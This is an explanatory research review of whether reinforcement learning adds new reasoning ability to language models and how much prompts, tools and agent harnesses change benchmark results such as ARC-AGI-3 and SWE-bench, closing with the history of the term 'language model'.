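| Training steps | Pass@1, training problems | Pass@256, training problems | Pass@1, new problems | Pass@256, new problems |
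|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The loss in pass@256 is about 43 of the 821 new problems, much smaller than the gain in pass@1. Most of that loss came in the later training steps. After 150 steps with each of six algorithms, pass@256 on the new problems was between 67.0 and 69.7 per cent, close to the base model's score. Some of the narrowing may therefore come from training for a long time on the same 2,000 problems.

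The team also compared public base models of 7 to 32 billion weights with versions that other groups had trained by reinforcement learning. On every mathematics benchmark, the trained models scored higher at small k, but the base models overtook them once k reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of university-level questions, the 32-billion-weight base model scored about 9 percentage points higher than its trained version at k = 128. On the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, a 7-billion-weight base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. Its trained version solved 19, all among those 23.

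A loss of variety is only part of the explanation. Trained models tend to give similar answers each time, so Yue and colleagues raised a trained model's sampling temperature until its output was as varied as the base model's. This improved the trained model's results slightly, but the base model still overtook it.

Lucky guesses are a more serious worry. The checker tests only the final answer, and every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. The researchers made up to 1,024 attempts per problem, and that many random guesses would have a 64 per cent chance of including the right number. They therefore removed problems that the model could sometimes get right without any reasoning, and read the attempts that reached the right answer on the hardest remaining problems. The base model had answered seven of these. One case was unclear, but they found at least one sound solution for five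 of the other six. They also found sound solutions to 24 of 25 hard questions from GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems.

Even so, it is not always clear whether a solution counts as sound. In one solution printed as a correct example, the model has to find how many residents of a town own each of four kinds of object. It sets up the right equation, but writes 1,924 instead of 2,024 for the sum and 805 instead of 905. The two errors cancel, so its answer, 73, is right. The programming results are more convincing, since a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of unit tests by luck. They show the same crossover, although those experiments started from models that had already gone through other post-training.

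Distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's written solutions, had a different effect. Yue and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a version trained on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model. The distilled version stayed clearly ahead at every k they tested. Reinforcement learning depends on the model writing a good solution itself, while distillation supplies one. When a developer uses both methods, not every new ability can be credited to reinforcement learning.

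### Better reasoning by sampling alone

If reinforcement learning mostly makes good answers more frequent, it should be possible to get much of the benefit without any training. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tried this with a method called power sampling. An ordinary sampler produces a text x with the probability p(x) that the model gives it. Power sampling aims to produce each text with a probability proportional to

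p(x)^α

with α set to 4. If the model considers one answer twice as likely as another, power sampling should produce it 16 times as often.

Power sampling differs from lowering the temperature, which sharpens the choice of each token separately. Suppose an answer can begin in two ways. The first has a probability of 0.4 and leads to only one answer. The second has a probability of 0.6 but splits evenly into three answers, each with a probability of 0.2. Lowering the temperature sharpens the choice between the beginnings alone, which raises the probability of the second to 84 per cent. Power sampling with the same strength sharpens the probabilities of complete answers, and so gives the first beginning a probability of 84 per cent, because it leads to the single most likely answer. Karan and Du think this matters in reasoning, where an early step that seems promising can leave the model with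 no good way to continue.

No computer can add up the probabilities of all possible texts, so the method approximates them. The sampler writes a block of tokens, picks a random point in the text so far and rewrites everything after it. It then keeps either the old version or the new one, with odds that favour the version to which the model gives a higher probability. It repeats the rewriting and choosing ten times before starting the next block, without using a checker to identify right answers.

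The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on competition mathematics (MATH500), short Python programs (HumanEval) and difficult science questions (GPQA). The reinforcement learning used only mathematics problems.

| Method | MATH500 | HumanEval | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 49.6% | 32.9% | 27.8% |
| Low temperature | 69.0% | 51.2% | 35.3% |
| Power sampling | 74.8% | 57.3% | 38.9% |
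| Reinforcement learning | 78.5% | 53.7% | 39.9% |

Power sampling nearly matched reinforcement learning in mathematics and science and beat it in programming, so the base model's weights already held most of what these tests require. Lowering the temperature alone closed two-thirds of the gap on MATH500, so ordinary sampling makes a base model look much weaker than it is.

Power sampling needs more computation, generating about 8.8 times as many tokens. Later work has tried to reduce this. *Sample Where You Struggle* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) rewrites text only near points where the model's prediction of the next token is uncertain. *Power-SMC* (2026) handles many candidate texts in parallel and did at least as well as the original sampler in 13 of 16 comparisons.

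Power sampling has not held up as well on harder problems. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested it on two newer base models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, against versions they had trained with reinforcement learning. On MATH-500, power sampling raised Qwen3-4B's score from 71.1 to 73.5 per cent, while reinforcement learning raised it to 84.4. On AIME problems from 2024 and 2025, power sampling gave no consistent improvement over always taking the most likely token. It also made long answers go wrong more often, with the share of AIME responses lacking a final answer rising from 12.2 to 22.4 per cent and more responses getting stuck repeating themselves. Power sampling can find a good short solution to which the model already assigns high probability, but when a problem needs a long, difficult solution, the most likely text may be wrong.

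### A few different decisions

Zhang and colleagues also looked at which tokens account for the improvement. They ran the base and trained versions of Qwen3-4B side by side on 120 AIME problems. The base model wrote the answer, but wherever the two models disagreed about the most likely next token, the researchers used the trained model's choice. This happened at about 4 per cent of positions. On a single attempt, the base model's accuracy was 10.0 per cent, the trained model's was 19.3 per cent and the combination's was 18.4 per cent, so the combination recovered 90 per cent of the gain.

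Some of the gain came simply from the opening word. The trained model began its answers with "Alright", and forcing the base model to do the same raised its accuracy to 13.2 per cent. Later word choices mattered more and were hard to imitate. The trained model often wrote "Wait" before checking its work, but when the team made the base model write "Wait" at fixed kinds of places, accuracy fell to 4.5 per cent. Most of the borrowed tokens were ordinary words with no obvious connection to reasoning. The trained model had apparently learned which word to choose in a particular situation.

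At 256 attempts, the base and trained models scored about the same, 61.6 and 61.4 per cent, much as Yue and colleagues would predict. The combination scored 67.5 per cent. Its lead over the trained model is statistically significant, but its lead over the base model could be due to chance. So the trained model's choices can help solve problems that it rarely solves alone because its answers have become less varied. Its score with many attempts therefore understates what it has learned.

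### The 29 problems

In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) looked for what reinforcement learning changes inside the network. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal numbers into thousands of features, many of which are active on a recognisable kind of text. They applied the same autoencoder to 13 checkpoints of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to see which features grew stronger during training.

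Most of the features that grew concerned layout, such as paragraph breaks, the start of a new step and the marks around formulas. This fits the change in scores. The checker accepted an answer only inside a special wrapper, and accuracy by that standard rose from 5.0 to 17.5 per cent. When Du and colleagues ignored the wrapper, accuracy rose only from 27.5 to 30.8 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. The model had mostly learned to present answers it could already work out. Artificially strengthening the same features in the starting model, without reinforcement learning, produced about the same improvement.

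They then found 29 GSM8K problems that a related model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, got wrong before training and right afterwards. Before training, the model solved all 29 at least once in 64 attempts. This suggests that the ability was already there, but the problems were not far out of reach. The untrained model got them right 23.5 per cent of the time on a single attempt, and solved 60 per cent of them within four attempts. The result is weak evidence about problems that a base model solves once in 10,000 attempts.

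Similarly, prompting alone nearly matched reinforcement learning on an easy test but fell well short on a harder one. With a few worked examples in the prompt, the model before reinforcement learning scored 74.8 per cent on GSM8K, while the trained model scored 76.0 per cent without examples. On the harder MATH-500 problems, the examples brought the original model only to 45.2 per cent, compared with 61.4 per cent for the trained model.

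Longer training also improved more than the format of the answers. Du and colleagues noticed that their scores had plateaued early because the training schedule shrank the size of each step towards zero. When they trained for another 2,000 steps of constant size, accuracy measured regardless of format rose from 30.0 to 40.8 per cent. They call this a "modest genuine reasoning gain". It shows that a short run can mislead about what reinforcement learning does, because the changes in format come first.

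### Training for longer, and at the right difficulty

The best-known case for new abilities is ProRL, short for prolonged reinforcement learning, which researchers at Nvidia published in May 2025. They trained a model with 1.5 billion weights for more than 2,000 steps on about 136,000 problems, including mathematics, programming, science questions and logic puzzles. The trained model succeeded on some kinds of task where the starting model failed however many attempts it had. The gains were largest where the starting model had been weakest. On some mathematics benchmarks where the starting model was already strong, pass@k at large k stayed flat or fell, which agrees with Yue and colleagues. The starting model had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's solutions, so ProRL does not show what reinforcement learning can do with a plain base model.

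This question is hard to settle with public base models because nobody outside the developer knows exactly what they were trained on. In December 2025, Charlie Zhang, Graham Neubig and Xiang Yue avoided the problem by training small models from scratch on artificial reasoning tasks, so they could control which basic operations and combinations appeared at each stage. Reinforcement learning raised pass@128 only when pre-training had left room for improvement and the problems were at the edge of what the model could do. It could extend a skill to a new setting only if pre-training had included at least a little of that setting. For the same amount of computation, adding a mid-training stage worked better than reinforcement learning alone. If these results hold for real models, Yang Yue and colleagues and the ProRL team could both be right, because they used problems of different difficulty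 relative to what their models could already do.

Cai and colleagues tried to find that edge deliberately. They gave a model up to 256 attempts at each training problem and sorted the problems by how many attempts it needed. They picked 10 problems it could barely solve and 10 just beyond its reach, had a teacher model write careful solutions, and fine-tuned the model on those 20 examples before reinforcement learning. They ran this cycle three times, so each model saw only about 60 teacher solutions.

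Across five models and three benchmarks, this training raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 percentage points, while plain reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. Counting each model separately, there were 538 problems that a starting model failed to solve in 256 attempts. The trained models solved 226 of these but failed on 38 others that the starting models had solved, which left 350 unsolved.

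It is difficult to say how much of this comes from reinforcement learning. The team compared the full method with the starting models and with plain reinforcement learning, but not with training on the teacher's examples alone, and such training, called distillation, is known to extend what a model can do. One starting model, DeepSeek's R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, also did oddly badly. DeepSeek reported that it solves 86 per cent of AIME 2024 problems, but here it solved none on the first attempt and only 16.7 per cent within 256 attempts. The test conditions must have lowered its score, perhaps by cutting its answers short, and some of the apparent new ability may be the model learning to cope with those conditions.

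The individual results are also less consistent than the averages. For Qwen3-8B, plain reinforcement learning raised pass@256 on AIME 2025 from 12.2 to 36.7 per cent, more than the method with a teacher did. For Llama 3.1 8B, it lowered pass@256 on MATH500 from 73.6 to 55.4 per cent. At large k, then, the base model beats its trained version in some cases and loses to it in others.

### Questions that take two searches

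Mathematics problems are unusual because they give the model everything it needs from the start. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) studies questions that require searching. In the hardest category, the model must use one search result to work out the next query. To find the nationality of a film's director, for example, it must first find out who the director is. Repeated attempts limited to one search each cannot replace the second search, so the team measured pass@(k, T), where k is the number of attempts and T is the number of search rounds allowed in each.

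They trained two versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the same 200 questions, one by reinforcement learning and the other by imitating expert solutions. All three models then made 64 attempts at each of 100 new two-step questions, with up to five rounds of search. The starting model solved 77 questions at least once, the reinforcement-trained version 81 and the imitation-trained version 73. On a single attempt, the starting model did slightly better than the reinforcement-trained version, at 36.3 against 33.5 per cent. The reinforcement-trained version overtook it at around four attempts and its lead then grew, the reverse of what Yue and colleagues had found.

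Zhai and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning "genuinely enlarges" what an agent can do, but their numbers are too small to support so strong a claim. After reinforcement learning, the model gained five questions and lost one. If each change were equally likely to be a gain or a loss, a split at least this uneven would occur 22 per cent of the time. On mathematics problems, where the team expected no effect, the same model gained three and lost three. The evidence that reinforcement learning worked better than imitation is stronger. The model trained by reinforcement learning solved nine questions that the model trained by imitation did not, while the reverse was true of only one. Chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 2 per cent of the time.

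Sixty-four attempts are also too few to show that a model cannot solve a question. A model that succeeds on 1 per cent of attempts will fail all 64 more than half the time. The starting model was already instruction-tuned, so the experiment does not compare reinforcement learning with a base model.

Zhai and colleagues' explanation is more modest than their headline claim. They found that training mainly changed how the model reasoned about what it had retrieved. It shifted probability towards strategies the model already used, "without meaningfully enlarging the underlying strategy set". If that is right, the new successes came from making rare strategies common enough to appear within 64 attempts, which is close to what the sceptics say about mathematics.

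### When the right answer is one in thousands

Much of this disagreement depends on what it means for an ability to be "already there". With unlimited attempts, a language model would eventually write any proof or program. Yue and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that their base models succeed within realistic numbers of attempts, such as 128 or 1,024. That standard is sensible, but the answer then depends on how many attempts are allowed, since the same problem can be beyond a model at 64 attempts and within its ability at 1,000.

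The budget also has to cover recognising the right answer. If a model is right once in 5,000 attempts and a computer can check each one, as with a formal proof, then someone with enough computing power can use that ability. If nobody can check the attempts, the right answer can't be picked out from the other 4,999, and for most purposes the model can't do the task. Pass@k assumes a perfect checker, so at large k it measures the base model combined with a checker that the model doesn't have.

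Making a model more reliable can also create abilities in practice, because long tasks consist of many steps. Suppose a task needs 20 good decisions in a row and the model makes each one correctly half the time. It will complete the task about once in a million attempts. If training raises the success rate of each decision to 95 per cent, it will complete the task 36 per cent of the time. The model could already make each decision before training, but it could not complete the whole task in a practical number of attempts. Short mathematics problems hardly show this effect, which may be partly why results on them support the view that training creates no new ability.

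Reinforcement learning, like instruction tuning, can add a lot of usable ability while supplying very little information. Picking out a right answer that has a probability of one in 4,096 takes only 12 bits. By Li and Liu's standard of realistic effort, training drew out an existing ability on the 29 GSM8K problems, but it would create a new one in the 20-step task.

### From small models to the frontier

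Nearly all of this evidence comes from models with between 1.5 and 32 billion weights, trained for hundreds or at most a few thousand steps, mostly on mathematics. Many of them belong to Alibaba's Qwen family, which responds unusually to reinforcement learning. In 2025 Rulin Shao and colleagues rewarded Qwen2.5-Math-7B at random, and its MATH-500 score still rose by about 21 percentage points, compared with 29 for correct rewards. Models from other families gained little or nothing from random rewards. A random reward contains no information about mathematics, so most of the Qwen model's gain must have come from ability it already had. Karan and Du's results in the table above come from the same model, and other models may not have as much existing ability to draw out.

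Leading developers now use far more reinforcement learning than these experiments did, although they seldom publish how much. DeepSeek's figures for R1 come to about 147,000 GPU-hours, roughly 5 per cent of the 2.8 million it had used for the underlying model, V3. In December 2025 the company put the post-training budget for a later model, V3.2, at more than 10 per cent of the cost of pre-training. xAI wrote in July 2025 that it had run reinforcement learning for Grok 4 "at pretraining scale". These figures are a year or more old and don't all count the same things, but they suggest that the share has risen well above InstructGPT's 2 per cent and differs greatly between companies.

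More computation does not by itself show that the effect has changed, because it could just make a model more reliable at things it can already do. But two of the limits that researchers have identified should matter less for the most advanced models. A stronger base model solves more hard problems at least occasionally, so fewer groups of attempts fail completely and more problems provide something to learn from. Developers can also use a wide range of new problems instead of repeating the same 2,000, and can train on long tasks with tools, where small gains in reliability compound over many steps. Yue and colleagues limit their conclusion to current methods and name larger scale and repeated interaction with an environment as possible ways to overcome the limit.

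The finding most likely to hold for frontier models is that the results of reinforcement learning depend on what the model can already do, since this follows from how the training works and appears in almost every experiment. The finding that base models solve more problems than their trained versions at large k, when each gets many attempts per problem, is much less secure. Testing it at the frontier would require giving a base model thousands of attempts at difficult problems and comparing it with the finished version, but only the companies have the base weights for the strongest models.

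## What do prompts, tools and agent software add?

A model's weights stay fixed after training, but what it can do still depends heavily on the software that runs it, called a scaffold. The model can't open a file, look up a date or remember yesterday's conversation unless the scaffold does so and adds the result to the model's input. A scaffold can also supply information the model lacks, rule out wrong answers, or let the model use more computation.

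| Part of the scaffold | What it does | What it mainly adds |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Describes the task, sets a role, gives examples | Information |
| Retrieval | Finds documents and places them in the prompt | Information |
| Tools | Run searches, calculations and programs | Information from a search, computation from a calculator |
| Memory | Keeps notes, earlier reasoning and summaries | Information that the model has already seen or produced |
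| Repeated sampling | Produces many attempts at one task | Computation |
| Checkers | Test attempts and reject failures | Fewer errors |
| Several agents | Divide or repeat the work among copies of a model | Computation, and sometimes fewer errors |

A prompt that tells a model to reason step by step both instructs the model and increases the computation it does, because the network runs again for each token it writes. A calculator adds no information in Shannon's sense, since the numbers in a sum already determine the answer. It still helps, because a network does a limited amount of calculation for each token, and the calculator reliably performs steps that the network might get wrong.

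Repeated sampling helps only if there is some way to choose among the attempts. Taking the most common answer works when the model already gives the right answer more often than any other. A checker can pick out a rare right answer, but checkers vary in reliability. A unit test reliably checks the cases it covers, while a grade from a language model, like the scores LaMDA used to rank its own replies, may be wrong. Rare answers also take many attempts to find. If the right answer has a code length of b bits, the system needs about 2^b attempts, which is about 1,000 for 10 bits and a trillion for 40.

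Several agents can work through more text than one because each has its own context. But agents that run the same weights tend to make the same mistakes, so approval from a second copy of a model is weaker evidence than a passed test.

### Pricing a part in bits

Success rates are a crude way to measure what each part adds. In *Agentic System as Compressor*, Zihan Qin and Hongrui Zhang of Peking University use code length instead. Suppose a sender wants a receiver to reconstruct an answer x to a question c. Both have the question, the model and the scaffold. The code length L(x | c) is the number of bits that the sender still has to transmit. The value of a part g is then

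value of g = (average L without g) − (average L with g)

The sender uses arithmetic coding when only one exact answer will do. If many answers would be acceptable, such as any story with the right plot, the sender can use fewer bits by running the system with one random seed after another until it produces an acceptable output, then sending the number of that seed. The receiver runs the system with the same seed and gets the same output. Identifying one of 32 seeds takes 5 bits. If none of the 32 works, the sender encodes the original answer in full.

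| Task | Part added | Code length without it | Code length with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia text with every line reversed | A program that reverses lines | 2.877 bits per byte | 0.742 |
| Chess games | A list of legal moves | 9.828 bits per move | 6.545 |
| Proteins with some parts hidden | A related protein as a template | 200.65 bits per protein | 116.80 |
| Producing a protein of a given family | Feedback from a checker | 402.99 bits per protein | 27.58 |
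| Questions from the HotpotQA benchmark | Two relevant documents | 24.46 bits per answer | 6.17 |

The relevant documents had a large and consistent effect, shortening the code for all 100 questions. A code length of 24.46 bits corresponds to a probability of about one in 23 million, and 6.17 bits to about one in 72. Two distracting documents reduced the average only to 21.52 bits and lengthened the code for 24 of the questions. When the model received the two relevant passages mixed with eight distracting ones, the average was 7.34 bits, so it could usually find the relevant ones. A success rate could have missed much of this improvement, because an answer with a probability of one in 72 still fails on most attempts. But Qin and Zhang chose the documents using the benchmark's labels, so they measured the value of having the right documents, which a real search engine would not always find.

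In the chess test, the list of legal moves saved 3.283 bits per move. This means the model gave the move played about ten times as much probability, because it no longer assigned probability to illegal moves. Even with the list, the model needed 6.5 bits per move, which is worse than treating all legal moves as equally likely. A chess position typically has 30 to 35 legal moves, so that method would need only about 5 bits. The model may still have ranked some good moves highly, since code length severely penalizes confident mistakes.

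In the second protein test, the checker accepted a candidate only if it had the right length, contained certain short sequences and matched the intended family in a standard database search. Without feedback, the system found an acceptable candidate for 68 per cent of the proteins. When the checker reported which sequences were missing and the system could repair them, success rose to 98 per cent. The saving of 375 bits per protein comes almost entirely from this drop in failures. A success takes only a few bits, whereas a failure takes roughly 1,250 because the sender must encode the whole protein, so avoiding 30 failures in every 100 proteins saves about 375 bits per protein. With a better way to encode failures, the same feedback would have saved fewer bits. The system again produced its candidates without a language model, by mutating known proteins, so the test shows the value of feedback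 to a search program.

Qin and Zhang also measured the effect of extra computation. The sender described a short story with a summary from which the receiver's model could write an equivalent story. Trying 8 summaries instead of one shortened the average code by 117 bits, from 292.1 to 175.3. Trying 64 shortened it by only another 48, to 127.5. The sender had the original story to compare with, an advantage that a system looking for an unknown answer lacks.

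Qin and Zhang describe their experiments as small and controlled, and warn against extending the figures to deployed systems. All the neural networks whose predictions they measured had fewer than a billion weights. Their measure also leaves out the size of the scaffold, much as raw compression rates leave out the size of the weights, so a tool that stored every answer would appear extremely valuable. Qin and Zhang recognise this and say that a broader version of their measure would have to limit both program length and computation.

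The value of a part also depends on the order in which the parts are added. Suppose two documents contain the same missing fact. The first one added may save 18 bits, and the second will then save almost nothing. In other cases, adding one part makes another more valuable. Unit tests are of little use to a system that cannot revise its first attempt, but may be very useful once it can try again. The values add up to the total saving only if they are all measured in the same order, and a different order can divide that total differently.

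### Thirty points from remembering

GPT-6.2 Astra, a model OpenAI released in November 2026, had scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark that differed widely between two setups. The benchmark consists of simple games without instructions, so a player has to discover the rules and the goal. The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people. With a setup adapted to OpenAI's models, Astra scored 100 per cent, according to *Results*, a page from ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark. On the standard setup it scored 70.3 per cent, according to an ARC Prize statement that Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

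Neither setup changes the model's weights. ARC Prize's standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface and lets the model carry forward notes it selects. The other setup, called the Provider Adapter, also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and uses "compaction", which replaces older parts of a long conversation with a summary.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) shows how agent software can affect a model's performance. It examines the poor results of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model still had access to its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each time. Once the history exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest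 messages. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old messages instead of deleting them, the score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and the model wrote about a sixth as many tokens. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score 48 per cent.

OpenAI had an obvious interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize found the same pattern when it tested the next model itself. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons before it acts:

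| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Cost | Provider Adapter | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

The amount of reasoning hardly affected the score with the adapter, but changed it by up to 45 percentage points on the standard harness. A plausible explanation is that a model that keeps its conclusions can build them up over many turns, while one that loses them has to do much more reasoning within each turn.

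The adapter preserved what the model had worked out. It gave the model no facts about the games and did not block bad moves. OpenAI trains its models with their reasoning retained, so the standard harness runs them in conditions unlike those of their training. Saying that software supplied 30 of GPT-6.2's 100 points is therefore misleading, because the standard harness could equally be said to have lowered the score by 30.

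According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied to OpenAI that leaving out each company's special settings makes comparisons fair. ARC Prize also thinks a future general intelligence should be able to solve the games with only the notes it chooses to keep. That is a reasonable test of how well a model copes with limited memory, but users who want to know what a product can do would learn more from the adapted setup. ARC Prize now reports results from both setups.

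In another experiment, ARC Prize let GPT-6 Astra write and run programs while it played. In a maze game with guards, the model wrote separate programs to find routes, handle combat and predict the guards' patrols. ARC Prize treats such results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, since its human testers had no such help. But the model wrote these tools itself, using knowledge from its weights. The scaffold added a place to run them and much faster calculation.

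Strands Agents, which makes agent software, reports a still larger effect: Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95 per cent with its harness, compared with an official score of 30.16 per cent. The two scores may come from different sets of games, so the size of the gap is uncertain. A company that sells or promotes a harness also has a reason to emphasise the gap.

### Coding agents in different harnesses

Programming agents give researchers more chances to separate the model's effect from the harness's, because many open harnesses can run the same model on the same tasks. But *One Recipe, Many Harnesses* (2026) points out that entries on public leaderboards often use different harnesses, some of them unreleased, which makes it hard to tell whether a better score comes from the model.

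Lewis (2026), in *Same Model, Different Harness*, tested one model with two harnesses on the same 169 real software problems from SWE-bench Verified. The model could see only 20,480 tokens at a time. The ordinary harness supplied the whole conversation in order. The modified one shortened old tool results as the space filled up and intervened when the model repeated itself or stalled. This raised the number of complete solutions from 43 (25 per cent) to 72 (43 per cent). The average share of failing tests that the agent repaired rose from 28 to 49 per cent. The same modification also helped three other models without further adjustment.

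The small context window probably explains much of the gain. A long error report can fill a large part of 20,480 tokens, leaving little room for the code the model needs to fix. The experiment shows that good memory management can help a model work within a small window, but the benefit may be much smaller with a larger one.

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) compares several models in several harnesses under more ordinary conditions. Over 642 tasks, the choice of task accounted for 32 per cent of the variance in success, the model for 2.7 per cent and the harness for 0.3 per cent. The last two figures look tiny partly because each result is either a success or a failure, which leaves a lot of variation unexplained. If about half the attempts succeed, these shares mean that a model's success rate typically differs from the average by around 8 percentage points, and a harness's by just under 3.

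The ratio between the model's share and the harness's share would change with a different selection. The models included Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and Inkling, all released in recent years by developers with broadly similar methods. Adding GPT-2 would make the model's share much larger, and adding a harness that could not edit files would make the harness's share much larger, since every attempt with it would fail. The test therefore shows that a developer gains little from switching between good harnesses, but not how much worse the model would perform without one.

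The choice of harness affected token use more than success. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in the Pi harness and 2.6 million in mini-swe-agent, while GLM-5.3 used between 3.5 and 3.7 million in every harness. For all three models, the odds of success were roughly twice as high when the agent ran a test after its last change to the code, even when the researchers held the harness, the programming language and the length of the attempt constant. This correlation may not be causal, because an agent may be more likely to reach a final test when the task is going well.

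A harness can also cause its own kind of failure. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) ran two models, Qwen 3.6 Plus and MiniMax M2.5, in three open harnesses on 50 tasks. When agents failed, they tended to reason badly in Goose, fail at verification or run out of turns in OpenHands-SDK, and idle until time ran out in OpenCode. The patterns were the same for both models. Two models and 50 tasks are too few to establish a general rule, but the results suggest that some of an agent's mistakes come from the harness rather than the weights. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, for example, 13 attempts failed because two harnesses gave the agent a different version of a program than the grader used.

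The large effect Lewis reported and the small one in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* are compatible. A scaffold makes a big difference when it removes an obstacle, such as lost memory or no access to files. The choice between scaffolds matters much less when they remove the same obstacles.

### Does the ability belong to the whole system?

In *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022), Murray Shanahan, a professor of cognitive robotics at Imperial College London, distinguished a bare language model from the larger system that contains it. A bare model can continue "The first person to walk on the Moon was" with "Neil Armstrong". In Shanahan's view, this shows which words are likely to follow and is not yet a belief about the Moon. A larger system may be able to consult sources, look through a camera or act in the world, and correct itself when it is wrong. The more it can do this, the stronger the case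 for describing it as knowing and believing things.

Shanahan was mainly concerned with when such words are appropriate, but his distinction also helps explain where competence comes from. Nobody uses a model's weights alone, since even a simple chatbot needs a program to sample its replies, and an agent that repairs software has to read files and run tests. Qin and Zhang therefore use the term "system intelligence", and Lewis recommends testing the model and harness as one system.

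The usual reply is that the same scaffold achieves little with a weak model. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 0.43 per cent on the organisation's official setup. GPT-5.6 Sol then scored 7.8 per cent, GPT-6 Astra 62.7 and GPT-6.2 Astra 70.3. All the models used a minimal interface that was meant to be identical, so nearly all of this improvement must come from the weights. The improvement need not come from pre-training, because the models also differ in their later training. Developers now use reinforcement learning to teach models to work with tools, so some of the skill needed to use a scaffold is stored in the weights.

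Weak models gain so little partly because they can need too many attempts to find the right answer. If a model gives the right answer a probability of 2^(−100), no practical number of attempts will find it. The scaffold would have to supply most of the missing bits in another way, perhaps with a document that contains the answer or a program that solves most of the problem.

People can sometimes build such a program. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that Tufa Labs won the 2026 ARC-AGI-3 competition with a score of 72.56 per cent, and that all the winning entries can run offline. They therefore did not need to call a leading company's model. Faisal also mentions symbolic reasoning and adaptation during the test. This adaptation may include further training, so we cannot credit the whole score to software around fixed weights. Still, a system designed for one kind of problem can make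 up for considerable weakness in its model. The general-purpose harnesses used with commercial agents contain much less knowledge of any particular task.

The ARC-AGI-3 figures also show why it is hard to separate the model's contribution from the scaffold's. The table combines OpenAI's results for GPT-5.6 Sol on the public games with ARC Prize's results for GPT-6 Astra on a partly private set, both at maximum effort. The comparison is approximate because the private games seem to be harder. GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8 per cent on them.

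| | Official or standard harness | Reasoning kept and old context summarised |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Moving from the worst combination to the best adds about 85 points. Changing the harness first adds 25 points, and then changing the model adds 60. In the other order, the model adds 49 and the harness 36. Both ways of dividing the gain are correct, and they differ because the better model makes more use of its memory. In this example the new model contributes more than the new harness either way, but the share of each depends on which is changed first.

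### The Aaronson–Ambainis proof

The same problem arises with one of the most impressive results of 2026, for which nobody has published the figures needed for even a rough comparison. *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (The Quantum Insider, November 2026) describes how the startup Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem about the limits of quantum computers, in early November. Quantum computers can solve some highly structured problems with exponentially fewer reads of the data than ordinary computers. The theorem rules out such an advantage for yes-or-no questions on most random inputs.

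The company's research system found the proof on the third day of a run, using an Anthropic model that is not available to the public. The proof checker Lean has verified the proof. Scott Aaronson, one of the two researchers the conjecture is named after, wrote in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (November 2026) that human experts have also gone through it and understood it.

A strong model must have been essential, because a scaffold cannot enable a model with no grasp of advanced mathematics to prove such a theorem. The research system must have contributed something too, if only by keeping the work going for three days. But a single success can't show whether the same model would have found the proof in an ordinary agent harness, or whether another model would have found it in this research system. To separate the model's contribution from the system's, someone would have to run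 both comparisons with equal computation, preferably on many open problems. Outside researchers cannot do this while the model remains private.

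## Is "language model" the right name?

People use "language model" for a base model that only continues text, for the chatbot trained from it, and often for an agent that works for days with tools. Critics find the name misleading for several reasons. Some of their disagreements are only about words. One way to spot these is to check whether the two sides would expect the same results from every experiment.

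### Where the term comes from

In the technical sense, a language model is anything that assigns a probability to every possible string of words or tokens. Brown, Jelinek and colleagues (1992), in *Acquisition of language models from text*, used the term this way at IBM. A next-token predictor qualifies, because multiplying its predictions gives the probability of the whole string:

P(w₁, …, wₙ) = P(w₁) · P(w₂ | w₁) · … · P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

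Such models are older than the name. In 1913 the mathematician Andrey Markov counted vowels and consonants in Pushkin's verse novel *Eugene Onegin* and found that they tended to alternate. Between 1948 and 1951 Claude Shannon applied the idea to English. According to *LLMs Unplugged* (2026), he was the first to generate text systematically from these models, which he did by hand using frequency tables. He began with random letters, then used the frequencies of single letters, then of pairs and longer sequences, and the results looked increasingly like English.

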